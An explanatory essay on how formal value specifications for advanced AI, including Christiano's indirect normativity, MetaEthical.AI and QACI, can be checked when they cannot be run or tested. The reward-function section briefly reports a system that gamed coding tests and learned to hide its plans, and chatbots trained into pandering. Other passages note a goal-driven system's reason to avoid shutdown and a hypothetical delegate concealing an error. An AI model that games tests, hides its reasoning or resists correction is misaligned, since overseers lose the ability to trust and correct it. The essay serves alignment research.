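# Checking a formal specification of values that cannot be run or tested before an AI optimises it

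## What it means for a value specification never to be run

A value specification is a formal statement of what an artificial intelligence (AI) should bring about, exact enough to give every option open to the AI a definite score. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems pursue what people want, have written several as possible goals for systems far more capable than any person. Some define good outcomes through a process that would identify them, such as people deliberating for a very long time under ideal conditions, rather than by listing them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this approach indirect normativity. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) offered what was, to his knowledge, the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions, though he did not think it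 was an adequate solution. MetaEthical.AI and QACI are later proposals of a similar kind.

The verdict of a deliberation like that can be meaningful even though nobody can calculate it. The number 7 raised to the power 10^100 has more digits than the observable universe has atoms, so no computer will ever print it. It is still a definite number, and its last digit is certainly 1, because the last digits of the powers of 7 repeat in the cycle 7, 9, 3, 1, and 10^100 is a multiple of 4. A non-executable specification likewise has a definite meaning, though no available computer can evaluate it.

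The usual mathematical form for a goal is a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome or action a number, with higher numbers for better ones. For example, Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, an article from a reference site on AI alignment, sets U(w), the utility of a possible world w, to how good the writer would judge w to be after an idealised process of reflection. An optimiser is a system that searches for the option with the highest score. An AI optimiser with this goal would pick the action with the highest expected U, which is the average score of the worlds that might follow, weighted by their probabilities. An action with a 90% chance of a world that scores 10 and a 10% chance of a world that scores −50 has an expected score of 4, so the AI would instead choose an action certain to lead to a world that scores 5.

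### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks that the specification describes what its writers want. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) expresses verification as the question "did I build the system right?" and validation as "did I build the right system?"

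A program can pass verification and still be wrong. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) explains software testing using a function that recognises leap years. Suppose a programmer receives the written instruction "return true if the year divides by 4" and writes a program that does exactly this. Verification succeeds, and a mathematician could even prove that the program follows the instruction for every year. The program is still wrong about 1900, because the instruction omits the rule that years divisible by 100 are leap years only if they are also divisible by 400.

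A program that reports every year divisible by 4 as a leap year passes some standard checks that testers use when they lack the right answers. Every leap year it reports is divisible by 4, but only because the program was written that way. It gives the same result when run twice on the same year. Comparing it with a second program does not reveal the fault if the second programmer worked from the same instruction. Someone who knows from another source that 1900 had no 29 February can find the fault.

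A proof of correctness has a conditional shape, which Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, write out as follows: if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the system's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. The proof can be flawless and the result bad, either because φ is false in the real world or because ψ was the wrong thing to require. Their example of a wrong ψ is a robot vacuum cleaner with the task of cleaning up as much dirt as possible. If it is able to empty its own dirt container, it will dump the same dirt and clean it up again, over and over. The requirement should have concerned the cleanliness of the floor. Russell and colleagues add that nobody can verify the specification itself, since "beneficial" and "desirable" have no separate formal definition to prove it against. (If somebody wrote one, the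 same doubt would attach to that definition.)

Some evidence suggests that, in ordinary software, wrong requirements have been the more serious of the two problems. *High Impact Careers in Formal Verification*, a 2021 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a 1995 remark by Tony Hoare, a pioneer of mathematical proof about programs, that failures of large and critical programs had nearly always come from inadequate analysis of requirements or inadequate management. This is one expert's retrospective judgement, not a count of failures. The post also reports a warning from the researcher Greg Anderson that a completed proof gives people confidence, which is misplaced if the specification leaves out some of the bad things that can happen.

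A commenter under the post suspected that programs with loose requirements had worked well enough because most users were not trying to break them. An optimiser is more likely to exploit the gaps. The commenter recalled a program learning to land a simulated aircraft on a carrier. Because of an arithmetic overflow in the simulator, crashing into the deck at very high speed earned a good score, so the program learned to crash, a strategy few human programmers would have thought to try.

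### Four obstacles to testing

Software teams find many of the mistakes in a specification by running the finished program, a prototype, or sometimes the specification itself. Amazon, according to the same commenter, sets aside engineers' time for writing specifications in TLA+, a language whose tools can search a design for faults such as deadlocks, where each part of a system waits for another. The engineers learn something about the specification even though they never prove that the real code meets it. There are four obstacles to checking a goal such as the verdict of an ideal deliberation in these ways.

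The most obvious reason a value specification is never run is that nobody can compute its score. Some specifications are uncomputable because they depend on facts such as which of infinitely many programs eventually halt, and no single procedure can settle all such facts, however long it runs. Others require a finite computation that is far too large to carry out, such as simulating a person thinking for an astronomically long time. Better hardware could in principle help with the second kind but not the first, though a tester today can't get a score from either.

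Even an infinitely fast computer could not run the formula, because the inputs it needs do not exist. The formula may refer to a model of a particular human brain, accurate enough to reason as that person would, or to the record of a deliberation that never took place. A rough substitute for the brain model would produce a verdict, but the tester could not know whether the real person would have reached it.

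Suppose a machine could run the specification and returned a score of 0.83 for some imagined future. There would be no answer key to check it against. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues) defines the test oracle problem as the challenge of telling a program's correct behaviour, for a given input, from behaviour that may be incorrect. For most software, someone with enough patience could work out the right answers by hand. Here the right answers depend on the conclusions of ideal reflection, and people who already knew those would not need a specification that points to them. People can check easy cases, such as whether a future in which everyone has died scores below one in which people flourish, but a specification could pass every such check and still give wrong scores to the strange futures that only a very capable AI could create.

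Mughal and Bilal argue that we can trust a verdict only as much as the source we would cite to defend it. For leap years that source is the calendar rule, but for a value specification it is ultimately the present judgement of the people who wrote it, which the ideal deliberation was supposed to improve on.

The remaining test is a full trial, which means giving the goal to a powerful AI and watching what it does. Smaller trials are a poor substitute, because an optimiser does not choose options the way a tester does. A specification might score a million options correctly except for one, which it scores much too high. A tester who examines a thousand options at random has about one chance in a thousand of finding it, but an optimiser that compares all million will pick it every time. A weak AI might never find the bad option, so a safe trial with a weak AI is little evidence that a strong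 one would be safe.

The full trial may also be irreversible. Russell and colleagues observe that a system that chooses the actions that best complete its task has a reason to avoid shutdown or any change to its task, because either would prevent completion. People who noticed the mistake during the trial might then be unable to correct it.

Ordinary reward functions share some of these difficulties. A reward function is a program that scores an AI system's behaviour during training, which strengthens whatever scores well. It runs constantly on real transcripts and ratings, but there is no answer key to check its scores against. Song and colleagues point out that training a chatbot to say what users approve of can teach it to pander to their opinions. They also describe a system that wrote "let's hack" and then found solutions that passed the tests for its programming work without solving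 the intended problems. People could discover this because the system had run and left a record. Even so, when the developer trained the system to avoid such plans, it learned to disguise them.

A full trial of a reward function is also dangerous, though less so. A reward that suits the inputs used in training and testing can favour unacceptable behaviour in new circumstances, but developers can run many easy partial trials first and can usually retrain.

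An agent that only maximises reward may take control of its own reward signal, which is a reason to have it maximise something else. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* notes this risk when it distinguishes such agents from ones whose utility function assigns value to states of the world. But that kind of utility function is harder to test. Testers can observe a reward as a number soon after the behaviour, but they never observe the value that a state of the world would be judged to have after ideal reflection.

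### Safety that people can specify but not compute

Whether anyone could write a specification of safe AI, and in what form, is itself in dispute. *High Impact Careers in Formal Verification* distinguishes three cases:

- Formally specifiable safety: someone eventually writes down what safe behaviour is, and finds a version that a computer can work with.
- Informally specifiable safety: someone writes it down in mathematics or philosophy, but no computational version is possible.
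- Nonspecifiable safety: nobody ever writes it down.

Indirect normativity and its relatives belong to the informally specifiable case, although the label fits them badly because their definitions aim at complete mathematical exactness. The post's author acknowledges that the line between formally and informally specifiable safety may only be a matter of tooling, since it is a strong claim that tools such as proof assistants (programs that check every step of a formal proof) could never handle something mathematically precise. The author would have preferred the name "intractably-formally specifiable", reasoning that a tenfold increase in engineering effort rules a method out in practice anyway.

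This caveat seems half right. No improvement in tools will let anyone evaluate an uncomputable function. But mathematicians routinely prove things about such functions, much as anyone can prove what the last digit of 7^(10^100) is without writing the number out. So "no computational version" means that the specification can't be run, but it leaves open how much people can learn about it by reasoning.

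People who think safety cannot be specified also have a serious case. Russell and colleagues judged that writing a utility function to cover an entire body of law, even literally, was far beyond existing capabilities. They also thought the result would be unsatisfactory, because legislators write law for human readers who already share the background values needed to apply it flexibly. An indirect definition avoids some of this difficulty by describing the readers and leaving the interpretation to them, but the description then has to be right.

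Another reason for scepticism is that a lower error rate in each implementation may not prevent harm from AI if that harm builds up through the average behaviour of many slightly misdirected systems. The forum post leaned towards this view, and put a probability of between two thirds and three quarters on formal verification tools not being a useful way to prevent AI catastrophe. That estimate concerned careers in verification, and it bears only loosely on whether a value specification could be correct.

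### Predictions that reality can check, and definitions that it cannot

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, explained in 2016 why an untestable goal is worse than one that is just very hard to measure. Suppose several programs predict how a person will answer a question tomorrow. Some are good and some are bad, and nobody knows which. Once the person answers, the developers can start to rely on the programs that did well, so they can get useful work out of the mixture without knowing in advance which program to trust.

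Several formal definitions of "paperclip" could agree about the contents of a desk drawer but disagree about a clip too small to hold any paper, or a loop of wire in a world without paper. No experiment can show which definition is the true one, because they all describe the physical facts equally well and differ only in what they count as a paperclip. People's judgements about particular cases are evidence, but an optimiser that maximises the number of paperclips will search well beyond the cases anyone has judged.

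Taylor saw the same problem in methods that try to extract a person's values from their behaviour. Such a method has to be right the first time, because a mistake in the extracted values doesn't show up the way a mistake in a short-term forecast of behaviour does when the forecast fails.

Nate Soares, Taylor's colleague at the institute, agreed that testability favours goals built from short-term predictions, but was less pessimistic about the alternatives. People learn a concept from a few examples, and if AI systems come to divide the world into the same natural categories, a few examples might be enough to identify the right one. That could well work for paperclips, but it is harder to see how it would work for the outcome of an ideal deliberation, because there are no examples of one.

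Indirect normativity depends on what certain people would conclude if they deliberated. A claim about their conclusions resembles a forecast, but it can't be checked against an outcome because the deliberation never happens.

Anyone who wants to give such a goal to an AI therefore has to settle two things beforehand. Write V(a) for how good option a really is by the standards its authors care about, U(a) for the score that the specification assigns to it, and Û(a) for the AI's estimate of that score. Nobody possesses V, and nobody can compute U. The AI acts on Û, and its error about any option splits into two parts:

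V(a) − Û(a) = [V(a) − U(a)] + [U(a) − Û(a)]

The difference between V and U is a mistake in the definition, and the difference between U and Û is a mistake in the estimate. The AI can still estimate a perfect definition badly, and a more accurate estimate of the wrong definition only makes it better at pursuing the wrong thing. Neither difference necessarily has to be zero. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) treats designing systems that avoid harm under an imperfect objective as a research problem alongside specifying the right objective. But before the AI starts to optimise, its designers need some answer to whether the definition is right and whether the AI's estimate stays close enough to it on the options the AI would actually choose.

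## Three goals written for a computer with unlimited power

Christiano's 2012 definition, MetaEthical.AI and QACI are attempts to write such a goal out in full, as mathematics or code. All three are written for a computer with unlimited time and memory, so nobody has obtained a score from any of them. They differ in their assumptions and in how much of each proposal a person can check without such a computer.

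### A person with an unlimited computer

Christiano gave the basic idea in the 2012 post *Formalizing Value Extrapolation*. He proposed putting an emulation of a human (a program that behaves as that person's brain would) in a hypothetical environment with powerful resources, and adopting whatever values it eventually settles on. The definition needs mathematical descriptions of the person, H, and the computer that person uses, T.

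Nobody has a complete description of a brain, so the definition specifies one indirectly. *Superintelligence 21*, a reading group's summary of Bostrom's account, describes H as the simplest system that would match high-resolution data recorded from a real person. Simplicity matters because many programs fit any finite recording. One could store the whole recording, play it back and then produce nonsense. If the recording is rich enough, such a program should be longer than one that works the way the brain does, so the definition should not select it.

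T is easier to define. One reader worried that an ideal computer might manipulate the person using it, which would make it as hard to specify as a safe AI. Christiano answered that T only has to run the programs it receives. The mathematical definition of a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, would be enough, as would a formal description of the programming language Python with unlimited memory.

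The person then works with T for as long as they like. Christiano expected them to begin by creating an extremely pleasant place to work, and to form a community from copies of themselves, emulations of other people, or people reconstructed from simulations of worlds like Earth. The output they eventually produce is the utility.

That output is a single number, and the AI's goal is to make it as high as possible. The calculation has no inputs, so it has one fixed result, but the AI's choices still affect that result because the people inside the calculation have unlimited computing power and can simulate the AI and set the number according to what it does. Christiano hoped they could use the number to steer the AI in detail, for instance by rewarding it for replacing itself with a different kind of agent. One commenter doubted that any self-contained calculation could represent the world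 well enough for this, and thought the definition would have to include the AI's observations somewhere.

The definition also has a gap that a reader can find without running anything. If the person accidentally starts a program that never ends, T hangs and the utility has no value. A reader suggested stopping the program, as one would on an ordinary computer. Christiano agreed that T could cut off anything that runs for more than, say, a million years, but the people inside will eventually want to run computations of any length, which a fixed limit would prevent. He said a complete safeguard would run into unresolvable problems of self-reference. Another reader proposed giving T an instruction that reports whether a program will ever halt. This would catch programs that never end, but then no ordinary computer could imitate T, however fast.

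Christiano checked the definition by publishing it and arguing about it. He told readers of the 2012 post that they would not want to run an AI with these values, but he thought an exact definition let people state their objections concretely. One objection he raised was that a person surrounded by infinitely powerful computers would realise that their situation was hypothetical, and might then change their mind about how much hypothetical people matter.

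*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, a 2023 blog post, objects that the definition hides moral decisions inside technical ones. Somebody has to choose whose brain to model, at what point in that person's life, in what surroundings and for how long. They also have to choose whether the modelled person can feel hunger. Hungry people think less clearly and are less charitable, which is a reason to leave hunger out, but the capacity to suffer from it may be part of what makes people care about others. A formal definition can make these choices visible, but no calculation will show which are right.

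### Christiano's later version

Christiano returned to the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report on how to get an AI to reveal what it knows, such as whether a diamond is still in a vault when someone may have tampered with the cameras. One part of the report supposes that researchers have succeeded, so that an AI truthfully answers clear questions about the consequences of its actions. The report then uses those answers to define a utility function.

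The obvious question to ask the AI is how good an action's consequences would be, but a truthful answer might depend on concepts that people don't yet have. Whether some alien form of life matters morally could be a question of this kind. The report therefore builds the judgement up in short steps:

1. A person judges only what happens to them over the next 24 hours, and whom they would trust to make the judgements after that. By default this is themselves, a day older.
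2. The AI works out which possible delegates each of its actions would lead to, and the person's preferences select among them.
3. Each delegate chooses the next in the same way, and over many rounds the delegates become wiser.
4. Delegates far along the chain understand the distant future well enough to evaluate it, and the people at the start defer to them.

Christiano explained the change when a reader asked what had been wrong with the 2012 version. He was mainly concerned that an AI might be capable enough to acquire power but unable to reason about such an abstract definition. The new version relies on predictions that a power-seeking AI should be able to make anyway, about people in the real world whom the AI is protecting. A lesser concern was that the hypothetical people in the 2012 version lived so differently from real people that they might reach bad, or at least different, conclusions.

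The revision makes the beginning of the definition much easier to check. It starts with a forecast of what a person will think of their own situation tomorrow, which is the sort of short-term forecast Taylor recommended, and developers can check it by waiting and asking. They can't check forecasts about the hundredth delegate this way. A late delegate might also realise that something went wrong long ago but keep quiet, because an honest report would steer the AI towards a different future in which that delegate never exists. Christiano said it wasn't clear how to handle this. The definition also depends on having a truthful AI, and the rest of the report is about how to get one.

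### MetaEthical.AI

June Ku used an explicit theory in place of Christiano's open-ended deliberation. Ku describes the project as a formal, programmed theory of metasemantics (what makes a thought refer to one thing and not another) and metaethics (what moral claims mean and what could make them true). The program assumes unlimited computation and takes as input a complete low-level causal model of the world and similar models of the adult human brains in it.

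Ku wrote it in setlX, a little-known programming language based on set theory. A philosopher could read the code as mathematics, but setlX also has a compiler that catches some mistakes and a console in which Ku could try out small pieces.

The sequence of steps appears in Ku's outline, *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* (2019). A causal model describes a brain only as physical states, so the program first has to find the beliefs and preferences in it. It searches for a decision algorithm, a formal object with degrees of belief, preferences and rules for changing them, together with a mapping m that translates brain states into states of that algorithm. Write B(s) for the brain state that follows s, and D for one step of the decision algorithm. In simplified form, the mapping must satisfy

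m(B(s)) = D(m(s))

for every brain state s. Letting the brain run for a step and then translating has to give the same result as translating first and then letting the algorithm run.

This condition is far too weak by itself. An algorithm that never does anything satisfies it if the mapping translates every brain state into the same idle state. Ku therefore adds requirements that favour an algorithm that compresses the brain's behaviour well, has coherent probabilities, chooses suitable means to its ends, and explains as much of the brain as possible. The idle algorithm fails the last requirement because it explains nothing about the brain.

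The next step is to extrapolate the values. Besides preferences about what to do, people have higher-order preferences about what to value and how to decide. The program simulates every possible continuation of a person and combines the utility functions of these later selves. It gives more weight to continuations that are likely, that make good choices by the person's own higher-order preferences, and that remain the same agent in the relevant sense. Ku had first tried to extract the higher-order preferences and apply them directly, but concluded that brains are too messy for that.

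The requirement of sameness is meant to exclude distortions, which Ku defines as changes in value caused by anything other than satisfying the person's higher-order standards, such as noise, bias or mere association. A reader asked how the program could recognise a distortion, since one person's bias may be another person's taste. Ku replied by repeating the definition, which answers the question only if the program has already found the right higher-order standards in the brain.

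Finally, the program translates each person's values from that person's own concepts into events in the world, so that it can compare values between people. A social welfare function, a rule for combining many people's preferences, then picks something like their centre of gravity. The AI receives the resulting ranking as its goal.

Ku checked this in more ways than Christiano could check his definition. Early on, Ku often wrote out a component that had seemed straightforward and found that its philosophy was not yet clear. Gradually the problems became technical details, and eventually Ku stopped finding those too. Ku then began writing automated tests, which uncovered more bugs. Most were minor enough that a sympathetic programmer could have worked out what was intended.

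When Ku reported this, about 42% of the procedures had an automated test, generally the easier ones with simple test cases. Ku observed that code for an infinitely powerful computer is hard to test on existing machines. Better tools might help, especially ones that replace a part needing too much computation with a simple stand-in that returns a prepared answer. Ku expected the untested parts to contain many more bugs, but only minor ones. The tested parts are weak evidence for that, since they were the easy ones. Unlike a sympathetic programmer, an optimiser will also follow the code as written wherever it differs from the intention.

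A reader of the outline found a more serious mistake. The social welfare function ranked outcomes without measuring how far apart they were, so the AI could not compare a middling outcome with a gamble between the best and the worst. Suppose people rank A above B and B above C. Utilities of 10, 9 and 0 fit this ranking, and so do 10, 1 and 0. An even chance of A or C has an expected utility of 5 in both cases, so an AI using the first set would choose B and an AI using the second would take the gamble. Ku agreed and said the preferences would have to range over lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes.

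A test of the ranking procedure could have passed despite this mistake, because the procedure did return a ranking. But an AI acting under uncertainty needs more than a ranking. The same reader pointed out that the compromise also depends on how the world model divides up outcomes. If the model merges two outcomes that everyone agrees are the same, the distances between people's rankings change, and the compromise may change too. Ku's prototype assumed that the right division was given.

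### QACI

QACI (question-answer counterfactual interval), by Leake and Persson of the research organisation Orthogonal, uses stored data instead of a description of a brain. Someone stores a question as a file on a computer, and a person reads it and later stores an answer. The formula defines what the answer would have been if the file had contained a different question. Orthogonal's researchers argue that a sufficiently distinctive piece of data is much easier to identify in a mathematical model of the world than a human value, or even a diamond.

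The formula starts from every universe that a certain kind of abstract quantum computer could produce. Each universe has an initial state, α, and a rule that gives weights to the states that may follow. One of these universes should be ours, if such a computer can calculate our physics. To find it, the formula uses the question file, q, and two very large files of observations, μ1 and μ2. The observations in μ1 come from before the question existed, and those in μ2 come from between the question's creation and the AI's launch.

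#### Finding a file in a universe

The location function, Loc, searches for a pair of programs, f and g. Program f takes a complete state of the world, ω, and splits it into the file b and everything else, τ. Program g puts a world back together from a file and a τ. They must satisfy

f(ω) = (b, τ), and f(g(b′, τ)) = (b′, τ) for every possible file b′ of the same length.

In a toy world consisting of the five bits 11010, the file might be 01. Program f can read the third and fourth bits as the file and keep 11··0 as the rest. To replace the file with 10, g puts those bits in the gap and returns 11100. The condition on g excludes a cheat in which f stores the original file and outputs it whatever the world contains, because that version of f would fail as soon as the file changed.

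Many pairs of programs may qualify, so Loc gives each one a weight. In simplified notation,

weight(f, g) = simplicity(f, g) × presence(ω) × average over b′ of [shared past(ω, g(b′, τ)) ÷ running time]

The simplicity term gives short programs more weight. Presence is the weight of ω within the stretch of time Loc searches, and Loc keeps only the states where this weight is highest, partly as a defence against agents who plant copies of the file. The shared past measures how much history the altered world has in common with the original, so a replacement scores higher if it changes little besides the file. Dividing by the running time of the two programs penalises slow ones.

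#### From a question to a score

A query puts a new question, q′, in the place of q and looks for an answer, r, in the future of the altered world:

QACI(r | q′) = total weight with which Loc finds the signed answer r in the future of the world containing q′

The signature is a long string calculated from the question and answer together, using a method designed to require a lot of computation. It marks the file as an answer to q′ specifically.

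The first question would be something like "return a good scoring of actions". The formula treats the reply as mathematics and ignores text with no mathematical meaning, such as "hello". A valid reply has to define a function u that gives every action a number from 0 to 1. The reply can also use the universe and the question's location, so the person could write a formula that itself sends further questions to other counterfactual versions of the interval. Orthogonal hopes to build a long deliberation out of many short ones this way.

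The final score combines the results from all the hypotheses about which universe this is and where the files are in it. If h stands for one such hypothesis, w(h) for its weight and u_h for the average scoring function that it leads to, the simplest version is

Score(a) = sum over h of w(h) × u_h(a)

Suppose only two hypotheses matter, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and they give an action scores of 0.9 and 0.2. The action's final score is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. The formula rescales the answers within each hypothesis so that a hypothesis does not lose influence just because its answer is harder to find. The AI then makes its best guess at a high-scoring action, which its operators carry out.

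An earlier version of the goal scored whole worlds, while the later one scores actions. Orthogonal expects this change to let weaker AI systems use the goal. Such systems might respond with something modest, such as written advice.

#### The unlimited oracle

Under Orthogonal's criterion, a goal of this kind must lead an oracle with unlimited computing power to take desirable actions. Designing a limited AI that does well enough is a separate task. An unlimited oracle makes no estimation errors, so Û equals U in the previous section's notation, and the criterion concerns only the difference between U and V.

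The criterion is clear, but nobody can test it because no such oracle exists. It also requires only that the highest-scoring action be good, since that is the one the oracle takes. A limited AI might overlook that action, which scores 0.99, and pick one that scores 0.98. A goal could satisfy the criterion even if the second action is a disaster.

#### Parts that remain open

Leake and Persson thought that they had filled in most of the critical details. They left these parts undecided or described them only by the properties they should have:

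- **Combining the scoring functions.** The authors mark the weighted average as a definition they are unsure of. They suggest a bargaining rule as an alternative, to make it harder for scoring functions to threaten one another.
- **The signature.** They assume a suitable calculation without supplying one, and they hope to find a formal way to ensure that neither the AI nor the programs in Loc carry it out. They chose the signature's length because it felt sufficient.
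- **Simplicity.** Any measure with certain properties will do for now, and the authors offer one possible formula.
- **The observation files.** These could be fixed data or could fetch information when the AI asks for it. For the moment the authors rely on the files being distinctive enough to identify one place in one universe.
- **Physics.** The quantum computer is a sketch, and they hope that it gives our world a weight that is not vanishingly small.

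The physics sketch also contains what looks like a mistake. It is supposed to measure how far a state ω2 lies in the future of a state ω1, and it does so by multiplying the weight with which α reaches ω1 after some number of steps by the weight with which α reaches ω2 after a larger number. Read literally, this counts any later ω2 as part of the future of ω1, even if ω1 did not lead to it. If a universe splits into a branch where the file contains q and a branch where it contains q′, later states in the q branch would count as the future of the q′ state. The signature may prevent most of the harm, since an answer to q would not carry the signature for q′. But the formula still defines "future" differently from the explanation, and a reader can find this by working through the formula on paper.

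Few readers are likely to get that far. One complained that the post had too much mathematics and too little explanation of its aim, and could see no purpose in the cryptographic signature. A reader who doesn't know what a component is for can't judge whether it works as intended. Another reader made flash cards for the post, and heard from someone who found them easier to understand than the post itself.

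### What can be tested in pieces

None of these goals can be run as a whole, but parts of each could be tried on a small scale.

| Goal | What its authors must assume | What people could try separately |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's 2012 definition | Recordings that single out one brain, and a person whose judgement survives a very strange environment | The search for the simplest matching program, on tiny artificial systems |
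| MetaEthical.AI | Causal models of the world and its brains, and a correct theory of belief, value and compromise | Most single procedures, on toy inputs |
| QACI | A range of universes that includes ours, files that identify one place in it, and a person who answers well | Loc, in toy worlds, and real people's answers to sample questions |

MetaEthical.AI has the most testable parts, because Ku wrote explicit procedures for what the other proposals leave to a person's judgement. Doing so made the proposal depend on more philosophical claims that might be false. A commenter on *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong* preferred Christiano's definition because it relies on fewer claims about what morality is. Ku's tests cannot show whether these claims are true, because the expected result of each test comes from Ku's own theory. A test can show that a procedure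 finds the higher-order preferences that Ku would attribute to a toy brain, but not that a person ought to follow such preferences.

Developers could rehearse the human part of QACI by giving someone a hundred different questions and checking how often the answers were valid mathematics and whether they defined sensible scores. Leake and Persson worked through small examples by hand, including a weighted sum of the kind that Loc uses, which came to 9/10. An example like this can confirm that the notation works, but a toy world of five bits has little in common with a universe where the same file might exist in many places.

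Another reader wanted Orthogonal to try its methods on an easier goal, such as making as many diamonds as possible, before relying on them for human values. Someone replying on Orthogonal's behalf said diamonds were the harder problem, because someone would have to define a diamond in terms of physics, whereas QACI only has to find a file and the person who answers can do the rest. If that is right, developers cannot practise on a simpler goal, and the whole construction has to work the first time an AI uses it.

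## How a limited AI estimates a value it cannot compute

An AI with one of these goals has to act on Û, its own estimate of the score, because it cannot run the formula either. Some of its uncertainty is about the world, such as the details of a particular brain. The rest is logical uncertainty, which is about facts that logic settles but that the reasoner has not worked out. For example, someone who has not calculated the billionth digit of π and knows no shortcut for finding it should give each of the ten possible digits a probability of about 10%.

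*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) separates the two kinds of uncertainty with the example of a computer whose program we know. We might be unsure of its output because a coin toss we didn't see determined the input, and more thinking won't reveal how the coin landed. Or we might know the input but not have had time to work out what the program does with it, which we could do by thinking alone. We are uncertain in both ways about the verdict of a very long deliberation, because it depends on what the person is like and on where a million years of their reasoning would lead.

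### Acting on an uncertain score

Suppose an AI can build homes for a growing population in two ways. Action A uses a nearby planet and destroys the simple organisms that live there. Action B uses an empty planet further away, at a slightly higher cost. The AI estimates a 60% chance that the deliberation would conclude that the organisms do not matter, and a 40% chance that it would conclude that they matter a great deal.

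| Action | Score if the organisms do not matter (60%) | Score if they matter (40%) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

An AI that acts as if the most likely verdict were certain will choose A, while one that maximises expected utility will choose B. The second AI also has a reason to keep thinking before it builds anything. If it could learn the verdict first, it would choose A in the first case and B in the second, for an expected score of 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96. Learning the verdict is therefore worth up to 0.06, but the first AI assigns no value to further thought because it already treats one verdict as certain.

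Christiano relied on this difference in an online discussion in 2016. Another researcher had objected that nobody could predict a very long deliberation exactly, and that it was hard to say what a valid "approximate prediction" would be without specifying the goal in some other way. The objection is a serious one if the AI has to predict the text of the verdict, because a predicted formula could differ from the true one only by a minus sign and recommend the opposite action. Christiano agreed that exact prediction was infeasible, but said the AI should maximise U(a) given its uncertainty about U, and that this was the appropriate meaning of "approximate". On that reading, the AI only needs probabilities for the scores, and nobody has to measure how close one text is to another.

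Christiano's article on Arbital extends the idea by having the deliberation judge actions directly. People then don't have to decide beforehand how an AI should work out an action's consequences, because they can leave that to the deliberation too. Christiano argues that the deliberation needs to be only as wise as the AI, because a benefit the AI cannot anticipate doesn't affect what the AI does, even if the deliberators would appreciate it. Being as wise as the AI is a much lower standard than people would demand of a process to which they were handing over the whole future.

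According to the article, an AI that is uncertain about the verdict can also be expected to behave sensibly in the meantime, but this depends on how well the evidence supports its probabilities. In the example, the AI switches to A once it assigns the first verdict a probability above 90%. If the evidence supports 60% but the AI's methods produce 95%, it will destroy the organisms even though it is maximising expected utility correctly.

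### Logical induction

Ordinary probability theory cannot supply these probabilities, because it describes a reasoner who already knows every mathematical truth. Let φ be the claim that the billionth digit of π is a 7. If φ is true, then 1 + 1 = 2 implies it, because no consistent mathematics makes 1 + 1 = 2 true and φ false. Under the laws of probability, a claim is at least as probable as anything that implies it, so a perfect reasoner would have to be as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2.

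Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a standard for reasoners who don't. They treat probabilities as prices in a market, where a share in φ pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. The definition has four parts:

- A **deductive process** is a computable procedure that publishes a growing list of proved sentences. D_n is the list on day n.
- A **market** is a computable sequence of prices, with P_n(φ) standing for the price of φ on day n.
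- A **trader** sees the day and the prices so far, and buys and sells shares. Its orders must vary continuously with the prices. It is efficiently computable if the time it needs to plan its trades for day n grows no faster than some polynomial in n.
- A trader **exploits** the market if its possible net worth has a lower limit but no upper limit. The possible values are those it could have on any day n, under any assignment of true and false to sentences that is consistent with D_n by the rules for "and", "or" and "not".

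A market is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader can exploit it. For example, a market that prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever is not a logical inductor, because a trader can exploit it by buying one share a day. Once the proof appears, every share is worth $1, so the trader gains 50 cents a day without limit, having risked only what it spent before the proof. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process. Their construction combines the traders into one "supertrader" and finds prices at which the supertrader can't profit indefinitely.

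The most relevant guarantee concerns sequences of sentences. If an efficient program can write out φ_1, φ_2, φ_3 and so on, and every one of them is a theorem, then

P_n(φ_n) → 1 as n → ∞

however long the proofs are. Imagine a very slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although nobody can prove this in general. The sentence "on input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2" is easy to write, but confirming it means running the program. A logical inductor learns the pattern, and eventually gives each such sentence a high probability by day n, even if the run would take until some vastly later day.

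This seems to be what a value specification needs. The sentence φ_n might be "after n days of deliberation, the person would reject this action". If φ_n is true for every n, a logical inductor will eventually assign it a high probability, even for deliberations too long to simulate.

But the guarantee only describes what happens in the limit, so it sets no deadline and allows any finite number of mistakes first. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one if somebody changes its prices on finitely many days. An AI could therefore satisfy the criterion and still have nonsensical beliefs up to and including the day it acts. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) attach a similar condition to learning from observation in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, where they promise it "given enough time to think".

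The 2016 paper describes the algorithm as theoretically interesting but impractical, with poor bounds on how quickly its good properties appear. The algorithm also doesn't select which claims to work on, whereas an AI making a decision would need to concentrate on the few claims that could change that decision.

### Estimating an average from a program's structure

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Christiano founded, has worked on a different approach, called a heuristic estimator. It takes a computation and arguments about the computation's structure, and estimates the average output without running the computation on sample inputs. *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), by Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu, sets out the idea. The estimator treats quantities as unrelated until someone gives it a reason not to, and then revises its estimate.

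Suppose a program accepts a whole number if it is divisible by both 4 and 6. One number in four passes the first test and one in six passes the second, so an estimator that presumes independence starts with 1/4 × 1/6 = 1/24. Someone then points out that both tests require an even number. Half of all numbers are even, and among those, half are divisible by 4 and a third by 6. The revised estimate is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/12, which is correct and was reached without testing any numbers.

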